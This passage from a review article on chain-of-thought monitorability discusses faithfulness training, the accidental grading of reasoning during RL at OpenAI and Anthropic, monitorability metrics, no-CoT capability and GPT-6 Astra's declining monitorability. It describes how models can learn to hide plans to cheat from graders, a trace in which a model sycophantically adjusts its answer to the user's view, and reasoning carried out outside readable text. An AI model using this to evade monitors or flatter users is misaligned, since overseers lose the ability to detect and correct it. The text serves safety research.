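where $\phi$ is 0 if the outputs are consistent and −1 if they are not. For chain of thought, the second input changes a factor that the trace presented as decisive, and $\phi$ checks whether the new answer fits the stated reasons. Training can correct a mismatch by changing either the reasons or the behaviour. Changing only the reasons could leave a model that discriminates by surname and openly writes that it does so.

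Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid contradictions by giving vague or overcautious answers, so they propose combining this objective with ordinary training. They also cite a finding that consistency training can make models more inclined to agree with the user. Their paper is a proposal, but Hase and Potts (2026) tested a closely related method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

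Hase and Potts recorded a model's answers with and without a hint. A second model, the simulator, read the reasoning trace and answer the first model gave with the hint, then tried to predict its answer without the hint. If the simulator failed, the first model had up to ten tries to rewrite its trace to state the hint's influence. Training then made the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely.

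On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the rate at which the simulator detected the cue's influence rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning. In one trace, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned that eating a husband's last doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's view, and answered that eating it was fine.

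The model seems to have learned to report only particular kinds of influence. The method worked on new cues in favour of an option, but barely on cues against one. In Qwen3-235B, a combined score for detection and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% on cues in favour and from 53% to 57% on cues against. With more varied changes to the question, prediction improved by only about two points, and on two of four datasets this came from changes in the answers. Training on either cues or these varied changes did not carry over to the other.

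### Should developers train on the reasoning at all?

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives two reasons to expect a model's reasoning trace to be informative if developers don't penalise its contents. The model has no incentive to hide anything in the trace, and outcome rewards select traces that help it reach a good answer. The industry's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) treats monitoring as one of several layers of defence, and the Forum advises developers, other things being equal, not to train reasoning to "look nice". The argument is that once training has rewarded innocent-looking traces, they are much weaker evidence that the model is behaving well. Developers can go against this advice by accident, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*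 describes.

On the other side, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues that developers should be more open to training on imperfect signs of good behaviour, though it concedes that such training also partly selects for hidden misbehaviour. Anwar and colleagues want a dedicated training stage for monitorability, arguing that ordinary training is not guaranteed to preserve what a monitor needs.

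Yu and colleagues' results are evidence against relying on OpenAI's second reason everywhere, because an outcome reward selects for useful traces only where the traces help. Outcome rewards can still improve monitorability when training doesn't target it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found such gains, but they were negligible after training on very hard tasks, and allowing longer contexts in training could reduce them. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its earlier models, which is another reason not to assume that models will be monitorable by default.

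The two sides are closer than the question suggests, because rewarding reasoning for being pleasant is different from rewarding it for predicting behaviour. The methods also differ in how much the training weakens later tests of faithfulness as evidence. Jia and colleagues never score the text. Anwar and colleagues score it, but without a monitor whose weaknesses the model could learn. Hase and Potts train the model to satisfy a particular simulator on particular kinds of cue, so a good result on similar cues afterwards is weak evidence about other influences. All of these methods need a final check that was not used in training.

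How well the results carry over to the largest models is uncertain, but two comparisons are encouraging. Jia and colleagues' methods ranked in the same order at 4 and 12 billion parameters, and Hase and Potts' combined score on new cues rose from 35% to 70% in the largest Qwen3 model, compared with 35% to 61% in the smallest. However, the influences tested were mostly planted, such as a professor's opinion. Hase and Potts did not combine their method with training for correct answers, and Anwar and colleagues leave open whether their gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. Estimating mutual information also takes a lot of computation when a model acts over many steps. And as models get better at solving problems without a chain of thought, more tasks will resemble the puzzles on which Yu and colleagues' model earned its reward without needing its reasoning.

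## Observations of released models

People rely on released models, but researchers can learn less from them than from models they train for an experiment. Developers change many things between versions, and few people outside a developer can read its models' full reasoning.

### Who can read the reasoning

A developer can read every token its model writes, and anyone can do the same with a model whose weights are public, such as DeepSeek-R1. For most leading commercial models, outsiders must rely on summaries of the reasoning, reports by evaluators with special access, and system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model.

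OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning from users since o1-preview. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, says OpenAI mainly wanted to protect the reasoning from pressure to supervise it. If customers could read the reasoning, their complaints might push the company to train it to look better. OpenAI also wanted to stop others from distilling it. But hiding the reasoning prevents outsiders from checking what the company reports about it.

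Unequal access to their reasoning makes models hard to compare. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which one model monitored another for unauthorised side tasks. Access to the reasoning raised monitors' detection rate by over 50 percentage points for GPT-5, but by much less for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had GPT-5's full reasoning but only summaries of Claude's, which may explain part of the difference. Monitors also caught Claude very often without its reasoning, so there was less room for improvement.

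### Scoring monitorability

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI researchers propose three kinds of test. In an intervention test, the researchers change the prompt, and a monitor has to tell from the trace whether the change influenced the answer. A process test asks how the model solved the problem. An outcome-property test asks whether the result has some property, such as having been obtained by cheating. The score, called g-mean², is

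$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{present}) \times \Pr(\text{no flag} \mid \text{absent})$$

A monitor that catches 80% of the cases with the property and clears 90% of those without it scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that decides each case by a coin flip scores 0.25.

OpenAI released most of the test sets and the code for the score in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The release includes a filter for questions where chance dominates the measured effect of an intervention. METR had run into the same problem in its tests with clues.

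OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors did better with access to a model's reasoning than with its actions alone, and that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. It also reports that longer traces are typically more monitorable, but length itself may not make a trace informative. In Chen and colleagues' hint tests, the traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

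The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, uses "monitorability" more broadly. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the term covers whatever an overseer can learn from a model's actions, outputs and other evidence. A model can therefore become harder to monitor through its reasoning while remaining easy to monitor through its actions.

### Graders that saw the reasoning by accident

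Developers often use a language model to grade attempts during reinforcement learning. If the grader can also read the reasoning, the model being trained may learn to stop writing about its plans to cheat while still cheating, as in Baker and colleagues' experiments.

OpenAI has a policy against grading the reasoning directly, but in 2026 a new automated system found that graders had received it as input in some training runs. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists the affected models: GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5 was not among them. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that received the reasoning scored 1.5% of the attempts.

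Anthropic made a similar mistake with Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, exposing the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. It reported that the error affected only computer use, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. A separate error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in under 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training.

An audit of 100 randomly chosen episodes could have found the larger error. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that the sample includes none of them is $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000. The same audit would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. Developers can also change only the reasoning in a finished attempt and see whether the reward changes.

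Showing a model's reasoning to a grader doesn't necessarily affect how the model learns to reason. A program that only checks whether a spreadsheet has the right totals gives the same reward whatever the model wrote beforehand. A language model grading with general instructions about good conduct might penalise a stated plan to take a shortcut, even on an office task. The share of episodes in which the grader saw the reasoning is an upper limit on how much of the training could have affected the reasoning this way, but it doesn't show how strong the effect was.

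### How far OpenAI's evidence reaches

OpenAI reported "no clear reductions" in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It found no easily measured difference in rewards when graders could see the reasoning, and the monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the relevant stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again found no effect on the score.

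Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the additional concern about deploying these models. The evidence makes a large effect unlikely, but both measurements could have missed a small or narrow one.

One difficulty is that graders are noisy. Redwood suggests that two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree on 3% of attempts because their prompts differ slightly. If so, OpenAI could not detect a grader that changed its verdict 1% of the time because of the reasoning.

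The monitorability score also would not reveal that the model had stopped making a rare kind of statement. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the exposed attempts and received a lower reward each time. With 1.5% of attempts exposed, this would happen in 15 attempts per million. (The review gives 150 per million, which is a multiplication error.) The model could learn to leave out such remarks while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. Redwood estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind.

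In that case, the reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action while the model was planning it. Developers would mainly lose early evidence that the model had dangerous goals, and might pass those goals on by training later models on its text.

Whether such weak pressure can change a model depends on how much it was trained, which OpenAI keeps secret. Redwood roughly guesses ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of these were exposed to the grader and the reasoning influenced it in 1% of those cases, the pressure would have affected 1.5 billion tokens. That could exceed the entire training run in most published experiments on how quickly monitorability declines.

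OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning. All but one of them graded the reasoning in more samples than the accident had in any released model, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured did not change substantially. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But training may affect rare remarks about bad intentions at a different rate, so Redwood would like to see experiments that target them.

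OpenAI added several missing facts after reading a draft of Redwood Research's review. Redwood still concluded that the published evidence would not convince someone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively. It also warned against focusing only on accidental grading of the reasoning, because training a model on text from earlier models, or rewarding only its output, may change the reasoning more than these accidents did.

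### What models can do without writing

If a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, a monitor can learn little from reading that reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to measure this no-CoT capability. Models answer questions from 43 benchmarks without writing any reasoning, and researchers compare the results with how long people take. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take on tasks that the model gets right half the time.

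For example, if a model solves 80% of two-minute problems, 50% of ten-minute problems and 20% of one-hour problems, its time horizon is ten minutes. The horizon measures how hard the problems are for people, not how long the network computes. A model that has learned more facts or shortcuts can have a longer horizon without carrying out more serial steps.

UK AISI estimated a no-CoT time horizon of about 30 minutes on mathematics for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, by far the longest of the GPT models it compared. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical analysis of the model's system card, gives an expected range of 5 to 9 minutes based on Astra's general capability. It also reports UK AISI's warning that contamination may have inflated the 30-minute estimate. If the training data contained the test problems, Astra could have remembered some of the answers. This is a particular concern for no-CoT tests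 because recalling an answer may take only one forward pass, even when working it out would take many.

### Prediction quality and other causes

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines two indirect measures of monitorability. No-CoT capability is how well a model performs without writing out its reasoning. Controllability is how often a model follows instructions about its reasoning, such as a rule to avoid certain words. When OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models in March, none of the leading ones followed such instructions more than 15.4% of the time.

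The November study found that no-CoT capability improves with some changes to the network's architecture and with lower perplexity in the base model, which is the model before any training to reason or follow instructions. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For $N$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

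If a model assigns a probability of 50% to the 8 in 86 and then 90% to the 6, its perplexity on those two tokens is about 1.49, compared with 1 for perfect prediction.

Perplexity and no-CoT capability are plausibly connected because people often write down results without their working. A model predicting the total at the bottom of an invoice gets a lower loss if it can add up the items in one forward pass. Pretraining on such text is a form of answer-only supervision, so improving prediction should also improve direct answering.

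OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability, which is a model's ability to follow rules about its reasoning. It calls controllability and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning imperfect proxies, because a model may not do everything it can do. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out every step, and one that can follow rules about its reasoning may do so only when asked. OpenAI still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

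*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026) adds evidence on the first of these links. It reports a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and the no-CoT capability of the models built from it. The post argues that better prediction consistently increases no-CoT capability and that changes in architecture can increase it further. It also argues that all leading developers should publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

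A correlation across models can't establish that perplexity is the cause. Newer models tend to have lower perplexity, but they also tend to have more parameters, different training data and more reinforcement learning. Comparisons between companies need care, because perplexity depends on the text used and on how a model divides it into tokens. Whatever the cause, if developers can't make models better at prediction without also making them better at answering directly, ordinary progress will reduce what monitors can learn from the reasoning, even if nobody trains models to hide anything.

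### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card for Astra, from September 2026, reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. OpenAI compared monitors that could see only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or both. Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on its predecessors, so the decline was specific to the reasoning. OpenAI's regular monitoring of Astra uses the reasoning as well as the actions and outputs.

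Astra usually writes less before it answers, which gives a monitor less to read. *Astra is hard to monitor* attributes most of the difference in monitorability under ordinary conditions to this, and reports that monitors still learn enough when Astra reasons for longer, which fits the earlier finding about longer traces. Monitorability showed almost no decline on some tests, but declined more on tests involving destructive actions or health questions.

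Astra also had more control over its reasoning. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%.

Just before OpenAI published its explanation, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, which adds serial computation without adding text. Fortune (2026) explained that the method reduces the computing power needed for each prompt but leaves part of the reasoning outside natural language. OpenAI responded that Astra uses only a small amount of recurrent depth, with minimal effect on monitorability. Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at the company, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in architecture or direct pressure on the reasoning.

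Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on the reasoning is "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. First, models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Second, improved pretraining has made them much more capable without written reasoning. Third, models now mix reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. This third reason comes from how OpenAI trains and uses its models as well as from their intelligence.

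The critics' main objection is that the decline was larger than earlier trends would predict. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains a large part of it but argues that something else must have changed. Possible causes include recurrent depth and training data that may now contain many descriptions of how AI companies monitor reasoning. The post also notes that Astra's controllability rose during training, whereas OpenAI reported in March that reinforcement learning reduces controllability.

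Contamination may have inflated the 30-minute time horizon, the most striking number in the trend, which weakens the argument from that trend. The rise in controllability doesn't have this problem. OpenAI's November study found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase controllability, which makes the rise less surprising. Because developers choose how much of each to use, the finding also weakens the claim that intelligence alone explains the rise.

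Researchers had expected something like this. Fourteen months earlier, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, METR, UK AISI and other organisations had described readable reasoning as an opportunity for safety that might prove fragile. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

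Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the paper Pachocki co-wrote also asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that the European Union's code of practice for AI makes this part of a report to its AI Office. OpenAI published the decline in monitorability, which is why outsiders can argue about it. The paper could not predict how quickly monitorability would fall. It also could not predict which decision would matter most, and Astra's results don't settle that either.

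### Several changes at once

Astra may differ from GPT-5.6 Sol in at least five ways that could affect its reasoning:

| Possible change | Likely effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Better prediction in pretraining | More problems solved without writing | OpenAI links lower perplexity to higher no-CoT capability |
| Recurrent depth | More problems solved without writing | OpenAI reports a small amount and a minimal effect |
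| More reinforcement learning | More control over the reasoning | OpenAI's findings from March and November point in different directions |
| More text from earlier models | More control, and possibly inherited habits | OpenAI found that such data can increase control |
| More text about monitoring | Less written about sensitive subjects | Critics suggest this, but have not tested it |

A comparison between Sol and Astra measures the combined effect of all the changes. It can't show how much each contributed, or whether two of them had a larger effect together than separately. "General capability" isn't a separate change to add to the list, because developers increase capability through better pretraining and more reinforcement learning.

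Monitoring results are also hard to interpret when the monitor's accuracy differs between models. Suppose two models each misbehave in 1% of tasks. If a monitor catches 90% of the first model's misbehaviour and 60% of the second's, it will find misbehaviour in 0.9% and 0.6% of their tasks respectively. The second model will look better behaved, although both misbehave equally often. *Astra is hard to monitor* makes this kind of objection to the system card, in which OpenAI uses monitoring of Astra's reasoning as evidence that Astra is well aligned. Tests of what Astra did are less open to this objection.

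Repeated measurements make it less likely that the decline is peculiar to one model. UK AISI predicted in May 2026 that oversight would become harder, and has since tracked the relevant properties in its pre-release tests of models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) connects this to recent incidents in which AI agents did not behave as intended, including one during the institute's own testing. But a trend across releases has the same limitation as a comparison between two, because prediction, architecture and training methods have all changed over the same period.

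Separating these causes requires retraining a model with one thing changed, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4 Instant. Only the developer can do this for a leading model, and it is expensive. Outsiders can't even repeat the simplest measurement on Astra, because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version that answers without reasoning. UK AISI had such access, but only for a limited time, and could not complete its tests of how well monitors can oversee Astra as an agent.
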